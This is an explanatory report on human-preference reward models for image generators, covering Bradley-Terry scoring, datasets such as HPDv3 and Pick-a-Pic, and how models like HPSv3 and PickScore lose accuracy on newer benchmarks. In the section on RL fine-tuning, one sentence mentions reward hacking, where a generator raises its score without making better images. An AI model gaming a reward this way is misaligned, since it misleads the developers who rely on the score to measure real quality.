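# Human-preference reward models for image generators: accuracy, scale and limits from early to frontier diffusion models

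## What is a preference score, and which generators must it judge?

A human-preference reward model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image and returns one number, the preference score. Developers train it on records of people choosing between images, so a higher score should mean that more people would pick the image. They use the score in place of human judges, who are slower and cost more. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025), which describes a reward model of the same name, reports that earlier reward models learned mainly from images by Stable Diffusion and its variants, a family of generators that dates from 2022. The generators of 2026 are far stronger, so the scores may no longer match what people prefer.

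Most of these generators work by diffusion. During training, a network learns to predict the random noise added to images, given the noisy images and their captions. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often a few dozen times. Each step removes some noise, guided by the prompt. Closely related flow-matching models learn the path from noise to image directly and generate in much the same way. Different starting noise produces a different image, so one prompt can yield any number of candidates.

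This training teaches the network to reconstruct images, but doesn't measure whether anyone likes them. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, a survey by Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), points out that such stand-in objectives often diverge from human perception. Early automatic measures did not solve this problem. CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, can measure how well a picture fits its prompt, but when Ma and colleagues used it to rank 11 generators, the correlation with a human ranking was only 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement. The obvious remedy was to ask people. Having them choose between two images also means they don't have to agree on what "7 out of 10" means.

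### From choices to a score

A preference score is learned from preference pairs, each made up of two images for one prompt and a label showing which one people preferred. For most of the *HPSv3* data, between 9 and 19 annotators compared each pair on beauty, match with the prompt and overall coherence. Ma and colleagues then kept for training only the pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes labelling errors, but also pairs on which the choice was close. People disagree about images, so no reward model can be right every time on unfiltered pairs. For example, 20 professional artists who labelled 600 pairs for the same project reached a convergence rate of 80%.

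To turn choices into scores, most developers use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two images have scores r1 and r2, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that people prefer the first as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Suppose the scores are 4 and 3. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. During training, the network scores both images, the rule turns the gap into a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the choice people made more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to that choice, which is 0.31 if the preferred image leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one.

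The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 10 means nothing by itself, and scores from different reward models are not comparable. The formula also ranks all images on a single scale. If people prefer A to B and B to C, it predicts that they prefer A to C by a wider margin. A group's actual preferences may not follow this pattern, for example when some people care about realism and others about colour.

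Public leaderboards use the same arithmetic. Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous outputs, rates generators on chess's Elo scale, where a 400-point lead conventionally means odds of ten to one. One Bradley-Terry point therefore equals about 174 Elo points. In the ranking for 23 to 29 November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1430, and the June version of Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0 Pro was 26th with 1190. The 240-point gap implies that voters would choose the leader's image over Qwen's about 80% of the time. They would choose it over an image from the fourth-placed system, which was 48 points behind, only about 57% of the time.

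### Two tests that measure different things

Developers check a reward model in two ways, and reports of its "agreement with people" often blur them. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred image the higher score; guessing yields 50%. Rank correlation works on whole generators. The tester averages the scores of each generator's images over many prompts, lists the generators in order and compares that list with a human ranking. The usual measure is Spearman's:

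ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's two ranks. For example, *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares an automatic judge's ranking of 18 generators with that of human experts. The judge marks images against 56 criteria, so it is not itself a preference reward model. On Chinese prompts, the judge ranked FLUX 2 Max ninth and the experts ranked it thirteenth, which adds 4², or 16, to the sum of squared differences. The sum for all 18 generators is 74, so ρ is 1 − 444/5814, or 0.92.

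A high rank correlation is much easier to reach than a high pairwise accuracy. If a reward model puts generator A's image ahead of generator B's on only 60% of prompts, it will still put A ahead on the majority of 100 independent prompts about 97% of the time, because random errors cancel. *HPSv3* measured rank correlation over 12,000 prompts. Its reward model reached a correlation of 0.94 with people, while its pairwise accuracy on the same project's test pairs was 76.9%. The two measures can also rank reward models differently. PickScore was slightly more accurate than HPSv2 on those pairs (65.6% against 65.3%), but HPSv2 had the higher rank correlation (0.87 against 0.81).

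Averaging over prompts cannot remove a consistent bias. If a reward model gives higher scores to the saturated colours of one generator, adding prompts only makes the wrong ranking more stable. With only 11 or 18 generators to rank, a few misplaced ones also change the correlation noticeably, so small differences between published correlations mean little.

### Where the two images come from

Pairwise accuracy depends on whether the two images come from different generators (a cross-generator pair) or from the same one (a same-generator pair). Arena votes are cross-generator by design, and they are plentiful. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), which uses them for evaluation, describes users voting between anonymized images from competing models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on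 about 5 million vote pairs from more than 100 generators.

Same-generator data is harder to find. The main source in *HPSv3* is Midjourney, a commercial generator that gives users four images per prompt and records which one they pick. Each pick yields up to three pairs of the chosen image and a rejected one, but does not show how the user would rank the three rejected images. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 Midjourney images.

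A reward model can do well on cross-generator pairs without judging the individual image at all. A program that only recognised which generator made each picture and looked up its rank would be right about 80% of the time on pairs between the Arena leader and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, because voters prefer the leader's image that often. On two samples from the same generator, it would have to guess. No serious reward model is that crude, but style and typical flaws do identify generators, and a single accuracy figure over mixed pairs does not measure how much of the result depends on such cues.

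### What the scores are for

Comparing generators is the use that tolerates the most scoring error, because it needs only averages. A developer runs several generators on the same prompts and treats the one with the highest mean score as the best. Cross-generator accuracy matters here, while random errors on single images do little harm.

Picking the best of several samples, known as best-of-n, is a more demanding use of a preference score. The program makes n images for one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain depends on the score spread, which is the standard deviation of the scores over the images for that prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 lies on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 about 1.8, so four times the computing adds less than one standard deviation.

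Ma and colleagues combined both uses in a procedure that first picks a generator by its average score, then repeatedly picks the best image, blends it with noise and generates again from the result. The mean score in the second stage rose from 11.59 in the first round to 12.84 in the fourth. Selecting images by a score almost always raises that score, so this increase alone is weak evidence of better images. Stronger evidence comes from a study with 100 images, in which people preferred the results chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward, an older reward model, 87% of the time.

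In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the score changes the generator itself. Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization, a method from 2023, treats every denoising step as a decision and optimizes the whole sequence for a reward, such as the score of the finished image. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from May 2025, brought a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization to image generators. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and each image's score r_i becomes a group-relative advantage:

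A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three images score 8, 9 and 10, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Training then makes the denoising steps that led to the third image more likely and those that led to the first less likely, while a penalty keeps the generator close to its original version. To train flow-matching models this way, Flow-GRPO adds randomness to their sampling, which usually follows a fixed path from the starting noise. The randomness produces different paths to compare.

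Now let the three scores be 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1. The standard deviation is ten times smaller, and the advantages are again −1.22, 0 and +1.22. By the Bradley-Terry rule a gap of 0.2 means a 55% preference, close to a coin toss, yet the generator receives the same push as before. Division by the spread makes training insensitive to the scale of a reward model, which is convenient, but it also magnifies differences that may be noise. All the images in the group come from one generator, too, so this use leans entirely on same-generator judgement. (A generator can also learn to raise the score without making better images, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.)

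People's votes can show whether the training worked. In the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, the generator's Arena rating for image editing rose from 1256 to 1349 after RL fine-tuning. On the Elo scale, the fine-tuned model should win about 63% of votes against the earlier version. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports accuracy, best-of-n selection and RL fine-tuning as separate experiments, which is sound practice because success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

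### The generators, from 2022 to late 2026

The older part of the range includes four openly available models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), its larger successor SDXL (2023), FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen-Image (August 2025). Scores already differ widely among these older generators. HPSv3 gave an average of −0.24 to Stable Diffusion 2.0, the close successor of version 1.5, compared with 8.20 to SDXL and 10.43 to FLUX.1-dev. Under the plain Bradley-Terry rule, the last two averages imply that FLUX.1-dev would be preferred to SDXL about 90% of the time. This is only a rough guide because the averages hide variation between prompts.

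Human ratings exist for the newer generators. In May 2026 Li and colleagues had professional annotators rate images from 18 generators on five aspects, including image quality and creativity, using a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives the overall means for seven of these generators. The dates for the first two GPT Image models come from Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*, the date for Google's Nano Banana Pro from Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025), and the date for GPT Image 2 from International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

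| Generator | Release | Mean expert rating, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 5.25 |
| Qwen-Image (original) | August 2025 | 2.70 |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 8.63 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 2025 | 7.43 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | December 2025 | 5.45 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 2026 | 6.99 |
| GPT Image 2 | April 2026 | 9.10 |

The original Qwen-Image, nine months old at the time, came second to last with a score of 2.70. Its December update scored twice as much. Alibaba built the benchmark and entered three of its own models, so the results may be biased, though publishing such a low score for one of them makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. Annotators probably also graded with the best images of 2026 in mind, so the same images might have scored higher in 2025.

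A reward model for current generators must still judge basic image quality. In the experts' ratings, the gap between the best and the worst generator was widest on quality, at 7.3 points, compared with about 6.3 on creative generation. These ratings do not support Li and colleagues' conclusion, based on their automatic judge's scores, that basic image quality has become a standard feature and that leading generators now differ mainly in creative tasks and fidelity to the real world.

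GPT Image 2 did not lead for long either. Willison's blog post *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) dates the release of its successor, GPT Image 2.5, to 8 September 2026. The new model came in two versions, Flare for general use and Sunburst, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* recommends for detailed creative work. By late November, GPT Image 2 was fourth on Arena, Google's Nano Banana 2.1 was ninth and Alibaba's newer Qwen Image 3.0 Pro was sixteenth. Reward models can hardly keep up with this pace. Even the training votes for Arena's own reward model end on 7 June 2026, three months before GPT Image 2.5 appeared.

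Li and colleagues divide current generators into latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the image, and autoregressive models, which produce an image piece by piece as a language model produces words. The architecture of several closed systems is not public. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for instance, describes the sources of the training data in general terms, and OpenAI has not published the generator's design. A reward model can still score images from these systems because it needs only the prompt and the finished image. But when it misjudges them, outside researchers cannot easily tell whether the cause is an unfamiliar architecture, new training data or better pictures.

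## How do the main scoring models turn human choices into a number?

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS, four reward models from 2023 and 2024, set the pattern for later ones. All four learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry rule or an equivalent formula, but they differ in whose choices they learned from and in the network that produces the score. Researchers still use these models' training data. *FestDPO* (2026), which describes a way to tune generators that need only a few denoising steps, uses the HPSv2 dataset and an enlarged version of PickScore's with 851,293 pairs.

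### Whose choices the early models learned

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion. They selected 10,000 varied prompts with 4 to 9 images each. Annotators from a data-labelling company rated every image for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt. Each ranking contains several pairs (36 for nine images), so the 8,878 usable prompts produced 136,892 comparisons.

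These annotators had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) avoided this with a web app on which people judged images for their own prompts. The app showed two images, the user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the rejected one until the user changed the prompt. PickScore's training set contains 583,747 such judgements from 4,375 users. Knowing the intention seems to matter, since friends and colleagues of the researchers who tried to predict the users' choices scored 68.0% on a measure where random answers score 56.8%.

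Because the app was open, some prompts dominate the Pick-a-Pic data. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that 4.7% of the distinct prompts occur more than 50 times each and account for 34.9% of the examples. To limit the effect, Kirstain and colleagues gave each example less weight the more often its prompt appeared. The dataset also records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to fit separate reward models to the 631 most active people. PickScore does not use the user identifiers, so its score combines the preferences of everyone who used the app.

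For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues hired 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers, and had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts because 15% of the originals named the artist Greg Rutkowski. In the training set, one labeller ranked four images for each prompt, and each ranking yields six pairs. The 645,090 training choices therefore come from only 107,515 rankings, and one careless ranking can produce several wrong labels. The usual figure of 798,090 choices includes 153,000 from the test set, where ten people ranked each group of images. The two images in every pair come from different sources, so HPSv2 was not directly trained to choose between two samples from the same generator, which is what RL fine-tuning needs it to do.

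MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score) splits the judgement into several parts. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators per pair to rate both images from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. The image with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie. The researchers work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and 35% of the images came from its generator, Kolors.

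| Reward model | Images | Who chose | Pairs | Same-generator pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB | Recruited annotators | 136,892, test pairs included | All within the Stable Diffusion family |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, SDXL variants | App users, for their own prompts | 583,747 | Some |
| HPSv2 | CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, photographs | 50 hired labellers, one per ranking | 645,090 | None |
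| MPS | Six diffusion generators | 170 hired annotators, three per pair | 898,315 | About 20% |

### Scoring by similarity

PickScore and HPSv2 both use CLIP as their backbone, meaning the pretrained network on which a reward model is built. CLIP has two separate parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns the prompt into a vector of the same length. CLIP's original training gave matching images and captions vectors that point in similar directions. The score is

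s = T × (t · v)

where t and v are the text and image vectors, scaled to length 1, and T is a multiplier. The product t · v is the cosine of the angle between them, so it lies between −1 and 1. Without the multiplier, two scores could differ by at most 2, and the Bradley-Terry rule could never predict a preference above 88%. HPSv2's published scores use a multiplier of 100. Cosines of 0.28 and 0.27 become scores of 28 and 27, a gap that corresponds to 73%. Wu and colleagues published averages for 20 generators, from the early GLIDE to popular community models, and all of them lie between 23 and 28.3.

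Fine-tuning on preference pairs turns the chosen image's vector towards the prompt's and the rejected image's vector away from it, so a score that measured how well an image matches the prompt gradually comes to reflect the image's appeal as well. Kirstain and colleagues also trained on ties, with a target of 50% for each image. The penalty for a tied pair is zero when the scores are equal and 0.12 when they are one point apart. Both models needed little training: 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, which is less than one pass over their data. PickScore's training took under an hour on eight graphics processors.

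The main weakness of this design is that the image encoder works without the prompt. If a prompt asks for three red cups and the picture shows four, the score can reflect the mismatch only if the image's vector records the number of cups, and that vector is the same for any prompt. Encoding the image and prompt separately does save computing, because a program can store an image's vector and compare it with many prompts.

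ImageReward and MPS let image and text features interact before scoring. ImageReward is built on BLIP, another network pretrained on images and captions. A cross-attention layer calculates how relevant each part of one input is to each part of the other and combines their features accordingly. A small network then reduces the result to one number. The model quickly overfitted, fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones, so Xu and colleagues kept some of BLIP's layers fixed.

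MPS uses CLIP with cross-attention and adds a mask that depends on the aspect being scored. Each aspect is defined by a list of words, which for aesthetics are light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance and artistry. MPS compares these with the words of the prompt and blocks prompt words that fall below a relevance threshold, so only the rest reach the image features. For a prompt about a pink suit in bright light, the aesthetics score uses "pink" and "bright", while the score for prompt match also uses words about objects and positions. Without the mask, the network would give an image the same score on all four aspects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding the mask raised accuracy on detail from 59% to 85%, but raised accuracy on overall preference, the score most developers want, by only 0.1 percentage points.

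### Reading prompt and image together

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The model cuts the picture into patches and converts each patch into a token, the unit in which it also processes text. Image and prompt tokens pass through the same layers in one sequence, so the words "three red cups" can affect how the model processes the part of the picture with the cups. The backbone is Qwen2-VL-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion weights. A scoring head, a few layers added on top, turns the backbone's internal representation into a score.

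Ma and colleagues trained the backbone as well as the head. They used 48 graphics processors and went through 1.52 million pairs twice, about six times as many training examples as PickScore or HPSv2 processed. They resized every training image to 448 × 448 pixels while preserving its proportions, so images that weren't square must have been padded or resized to a different shape of similar size. A square image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, a common output size for current generators, keeps only 19% of its pixels, so small lettering or fine skin texture may be lost before the network processes the image.

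### A score with a spread

Annotators sometimes disagree or make mistakes, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats every label as equally reliable. Ma and colleagues therefore made the score a Gaussian, or bell curve. The last two layers of HPSv3 produce a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each image. To predict a choice, the formula averages the Bradley-Terry probability over all pairs of scores that the two curves allow:

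P = ∬ sigmoid(r1 − r2) N(r1; μ1, σ1) N(r2; μ2, σ2) dr1 dr2

Here N is the height of a bell curve, and sigmoid stands for the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a gap into a probability. (This standard deviation belongs to one image's score and is different from the score spread over several images for a prompt.)

Suppose two images' scores have means of 4 and 3, and both standard deviations are 1. With plain scores, the gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that people prefer the first image. With bell curves, the gap varies around 1 with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A gap one standard deviation above the mean is 2.41, which gives 92%, and a gap one standard deviation below is −0.41, which gives 40%. Their average is 66%, lower than 73% because the sigmoid curve flattens towards the top, so the larger gap raises the probability by less than the smaller gap lowers it. The full integral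 gives about 68%.

The lower confidence raises the training penalty from 0.31 to 0.39 if people chose the image with the higher mean, and reduces it from 1.31 to 1.13 if they chose the other one. With the means held fixed, the wider curves reduce the average penalty when people choose the lower-mean image in more than about 30% of such pairs.

A network with plain scores could also reach 68% by narrowing the gap to 0.73. The Gaussian version can instead keep the means apart and assign a larger σ to an image that is hard to score. But σ depends on one image and its prompt, so it can't represent how hard a pair is to compare. Two excellent images may each be easy to score and still be very difficult to choose between.

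Because the curves are symmetric, the image with the higher mean always has a predicted chance of being preferred above 50%, whatever the standard deviations. Any gain in pairwise accuracy therefore has to come from better means. In Ma and colleagues' comparison with the ordinary loss, the gain was a modest 0.6 percentage points on their own test pairs and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic's.

### How HPDv3 was built

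HPDv3, the dataset made for HPSv3, contains 1.08 million images and 1.17 million pairs. The images come from photographers and 16 generators, counting Midjourney as one. Ma and colleagues started with 103,700 prompts from HPSv2's dataset and ran newer generators on them, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.

Ma and colleagues also gathered about 5 million pictures from the internet and used an automatic aesthetic scorer to select 57,759 of them to represent the upper end of the quality scale. They had retrained this scorer on 20,000 rated images because the existing public version strongly favoured oil paintings. A vision-language model captioned the selected pictures, and generators made competing images from the captions. Because the scorer selected the pictures, the top of HPDv3's scale reflects an earlier model's ratings as well as the annotators' preferences.

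HPDv3's third source is Midjourney users' own choices. Another 327,763 older images came from HPSv2's dataset. Five of the newer generators (FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3, Kolors, HunyuanDiT and Infinity) contributed 221,092 images, about a fifth of the total. HPDv3 covers a wider range than its predecessors, but much of its material was already old when the dataset appeared in 2025.

In the parts for which Ma and colleagues commissioned annotations, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. Before they could start, each person had to match the reference answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs from the artists' set. Their instructions listed detail, text, artistry and aesthetics, and told them to consider more than how well the image matched the text. About 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40.

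The HPSv3 paper gives two agreement thresholds. According to the supplement, a pair needed agreement of 0.9 to enter the dataset and a confidence score of at least 0.95 to be used for training HPSv3.

It is less clear what the confidence score measures. In one example from the supplement by Ma and colleagues, 8 of 9 people (89%) agreed but the confidence was 0.98, so the score can't simply be the share of votes. The examples also list ability ratings for some annotators, which may be used in the calculation, but the supplement gives no formula. It is also unclear how the dataset's average "convergence" can be 76.5%, as the paper reports, when its threshold is 90%. The 76.5% may describe the votes before filtering or measure something else. Ma and colleagues give 59.9% for HPSv2's dataset and conclude that their own labels are more reliable. But Wu and colleagues found that two individual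 annotators of HPSv2's dataset agreed 78.1% of the time, so the comparison depends heavily on how agreement is defined.

The filter also affects what a gap between two scores means. PickScore learns from individual users' choices, so its probabilities refer to one person's choice. The filtered pairs in HPDv3 are labeled with a group's judgment, and the filter removes pairs that split the group. A gap of one HPSv3 point may therefore correspond to a larger or smaller majority than 73%, and only a test on unfiltered pairs could show which.

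The training mix was not limited to HPDv3's filtered pairs. According to Ma and colleagues, the 1.52 million pairs consisted of:

- 652,000 newly annotated pairs that had passed the 0.95 threshold
- 250,000 pairs from HPSv2's dataset, which a separate filtering model had helped to select
- 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic
- 120,000 pairs from ImageReward's dataset
- 150,000 pairs from Midjourney users' choices

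About 41% of the training pairs thus came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney, without the new agreement filter. The Gaussian loss probably matters most for these pairs, since filtering had already removed much of the disagreement from the rest. The Midjourney pairs make up a tenth of the mix and are HPSv3's clearest training in comparing images from one modern generator.

### Using the probability of "yes"

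A vision-language model can also produce a preference score without a scoring head. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, a ByteDance project separate from HPSv2, give the model a prompt, two images, a list of criteria and the question whether the second image is better than the first. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as the next token of its output:

r = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, instructions)

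A language model computes a raw value for every token in its vocabulary and converts these values into probabilities. If all tokens except "yes" and "no" have negligible probability, P("yes") is the sigmoid of the raw value for "yes" minus the raw value for "no". This is very close to Bradley-Terry, and when "yes" leads by 1, the probability is again 73%. But RewardDance's network processes both images together and can compare a hand in one directly with a hand in the other, whereas a network with a scoring head processes each image alone and a formula compares the two scores afterwards.

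Wu and colleagues at ByteDance argue that a scoring head fits badly with a model trained to predict the next token, and that the "yes" method makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining. They also train the model to write out reasons, using the output of another ByteDance model, SEED-VL 1.5. One training format puts the verdict before the reasons and another puts it after. When RewardDance supplies rewards for fine-tuning, the researchers use the verdict-first format so that they can read the probability without waiting for the explanation. The written reasons therefore cannot influence the score.

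When a model compares two images directly, the score depends on the reference image, so 0.8 against a weak reference may indicate a worse picture than 0.6 against a strong one. For fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues generate several candidates for each prompt, compare them in pairs and use a top-ranked one as the reference. Comparing every pair among 16 images takes 120 evaluations, whereas a scoring head needs 16. The formula also doesn't guarantee consistency. Swapping the two images should turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.2, but the network may favour whichever image comes second. However, direct comparison can represent circular preferences, which a single Bradley-Terry scale cannot.

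The ByteDance team also built a version that needs less compute. It takes one image and outputs the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image meets a high standard. The team uses this version to choose between candidates during generation, where speed matters most. Training combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a small extra term that pushes preferred images towards "yes" and rejected ones towards "no". Because two probabilities can differ by at most 1, putting them into the Bradley-Terry formula without a multiplier limits the predicted preference to about 73%, however obvious the choice. CLIP-based scorers solve the same problem with T.

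## Do the scores stay accurate as image generators improve?

Older reward models do much worse on newer test pairs. Ma and colleagues tested several of them on HPDv2, the dataset made for HPSv2, and on HPDv3. HPDv2 has no images from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, from 2022, while HPDv3 adds images from stronger ones such as FLUX.1-dev, from 2024. PickScore's pairwise accuracy fell from 79.8% on HPDv2 to 65.6% on HPDv3, HPSv2's from 83.3% to 65.3%, and MPS's from 83.5% to 64.3%. HPSv3, which was trained on both datasets, fell less, from 85.4% to 76.9%.

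The table adds CLIP, ImageReward and two more sets of test pairs. Both sets contain only images from Stable Diffusion and related models.

| Model | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPDv2 pairs | HPDv3 pairs | Change, HPDv2 to HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% | −16.5 points |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | −15.4 |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% | −14.2 |
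| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% | −18.0 |
| MPS | 67.5% | 63.1% | 83.5% | 64.3% | −19.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% | −8.5 |

The text of the HPSv3 paper says HPSv3 beats HPSv2 by 19.3% and PickScore by 17.2% on HPDv3, but the paper's table shows leads of 11.6 and 11.3 percentage points. The PickScore figure is a relative gain, since HPSv3's 76.9 is 17.2% more than PickScore's 65.6. The same calculation for HPSv2 gives 17.8%, so the 19.3% is probably a mistake.

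### Did stronger generators cause the drop?

The drop in accuracy may not mean that the old reward models can't judge the output of stronger generators. CLIP lost 16.5 points too, more than PickScore or ImageReward, and it was never trained on human choices, so outdated preference data can't explain its drop. The images may be unfamiliar to CLIP in other ways, but it is at least as likely that the HPDv3 pairs are harder to judge, or that the annotators chose on different grounds. They were instructed to consider more than the match with the prompt, which is the only thing CLIP measures.

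HPSv3 lost 8.5 points despite training on many pairs from HPDv3, which also suggests that the HPDv3 test is harder. If the harder test lowers any model's accuracy by roughly that much, the remaining drop is 5.7 points for PickScore, 9.5 for HPSv2 and 10.7 for MPS. This split is rough because a harder test may not affect every model equally. HPSv2 also had an advantage on HPDv2, where the test pairs and labels were of the same kind as its training data.

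The choice of the older test matters even more. On ImageReward's pairs, which are also old, HPSv2 scored 65.7%, almost the same as on HPDv3. PickScore scored 61.6%, four points lower than on HPDv3. If Ma and colleagues had used ImageReward's pairs as the older test, PickScore would seem to have improved with newer generators. Every model in the table scored higher on HPDv2 than on the other three sets. HPDv2 pairs images from different sources, including weak generators and real photographs, so many of its pairs probably have an obvious winner.

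An experiment with backbones also suggests that old training images may not be the main problem. Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP backbone under the same conditions as HPSv3, including its newer data. It reached 63.5% accuracy on HPDv3, slightly less than HPSv2 and PickScore, which also use CLIP backbones but learned from older images. Newer data alone did not restore the accuracy, although the training settings may have suited HPSv3's larger vision-language model better than CLIP.

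### A test with generators from 2024 and 2025

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that none of these reward models had trained on. It covers image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning, with 1,000 preference pairs for each. The image-generation pairs come from eight generators, ranging from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX to GPT Image 1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The prompts for these pairs come from five existing benchmarks and are deliberately difficult. Some require the generator to combine many objects, write text or use world knowledge.

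Hu and colleagues at Meta then removed easy pairs, which they identified using nine vision-language models. Each model compared the two images in every pair twice, once in each order, and a pair was removed if at least 90% of the 18 judgements agreed. Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale without knowing which generator had made which image. The researchers also dropped pairs with widely differing ratings, an average close to the midpoint or a tied vote. About half of the annotated pairs remained, and the annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on the remaining image-generation pairs.

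A second set of results comes from Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, who tested the same reward models on the same pairs.

| Model | Accuracy, Hu and colleagues | Accuracy, Kao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% | 54.6% |
| PickScore | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge | 64.1% | 64.1% |
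| GPT-5, as a judge | 70.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro, as a judge | 74.4% | not tested |

The last three are general vision-language models. Hu and colleagues gave them both images and asked which was better.

On these 1,000 pairs, ImageReward and HPSv2 are only a few points better than guessing, and HPSv3 is wrong on two pairs in five. The margin of error is about 3 points either way, so HPSv3's small lead over PickScore may be due to chance. That lead was 11.3 points on HPDv3, so much of HPSv3's advantage seems to depend on being tested with pairs like those it learned from.

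The two studies' scores differ by no more than 1.6 points for any reward model, so the MMRB2 figures look sound. However, Kao and colleagues' table mistakenly swaps the HPSv2 and PickScore results in the part covering the Pick-a-Pic and HPDv3 test pairs. It lists PickScore at 63.8% and HPSv2 at 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic, the reverse of Ma and colleagues' figures. It also lists HPSv3 at 74.0% on HPDv3 and 67.3% on Pick-a-Pic, below the 76.9% and 72.8% that HPSv3's developers published.

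Hu and colleagues suggest, as one plausible explanation, that the older reward models do badly because they learned from images of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. That may well be part of the answer, but a model can also fail on these pairs without having learned outdated preferences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no such preference training, scored just 50.4% as a judge.

### Filters, prompts and the mix of pairs

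An accuracy of 60% on MMRB2 can't be compared directly with one of 77% on HPDv3. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, it scores 75%. Removing the easy pairs would lower its score to 60%, even though neither the reward model nor the image generators had changed. MMRB2's filter removes pairs that are easy for nearly all of nine vision-language models, and most of those pairs would probably be easy for a reward model too.

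Accuracy also depends heavily on the prompts. Kao and colleagues break down the MMRB2 results by the benchmark that supplied the prompt. HPSv3 was right on 54.0% of the pairs with prompts from EvalMuse, the largest group, but on 68.0% of those from R2I-Bench, which tests reasoning. The same eight generators supplied the images for the whole test. The R2I-Bench group has only 128 pairs, so its figure is uncertain by about 8 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A change of prompts between an old and a new test could therefore lower accuracy by as much as the drop that people attribute to better generators.

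The share of same-generator pairs also differs between datasets. In MMRB2 it is 57%, whereas HPDv2 pairs images from different sources. Hu and colleagues report both kinds separately for the best judges:

| Judge | Same-generator pairs | Cross-generator pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |

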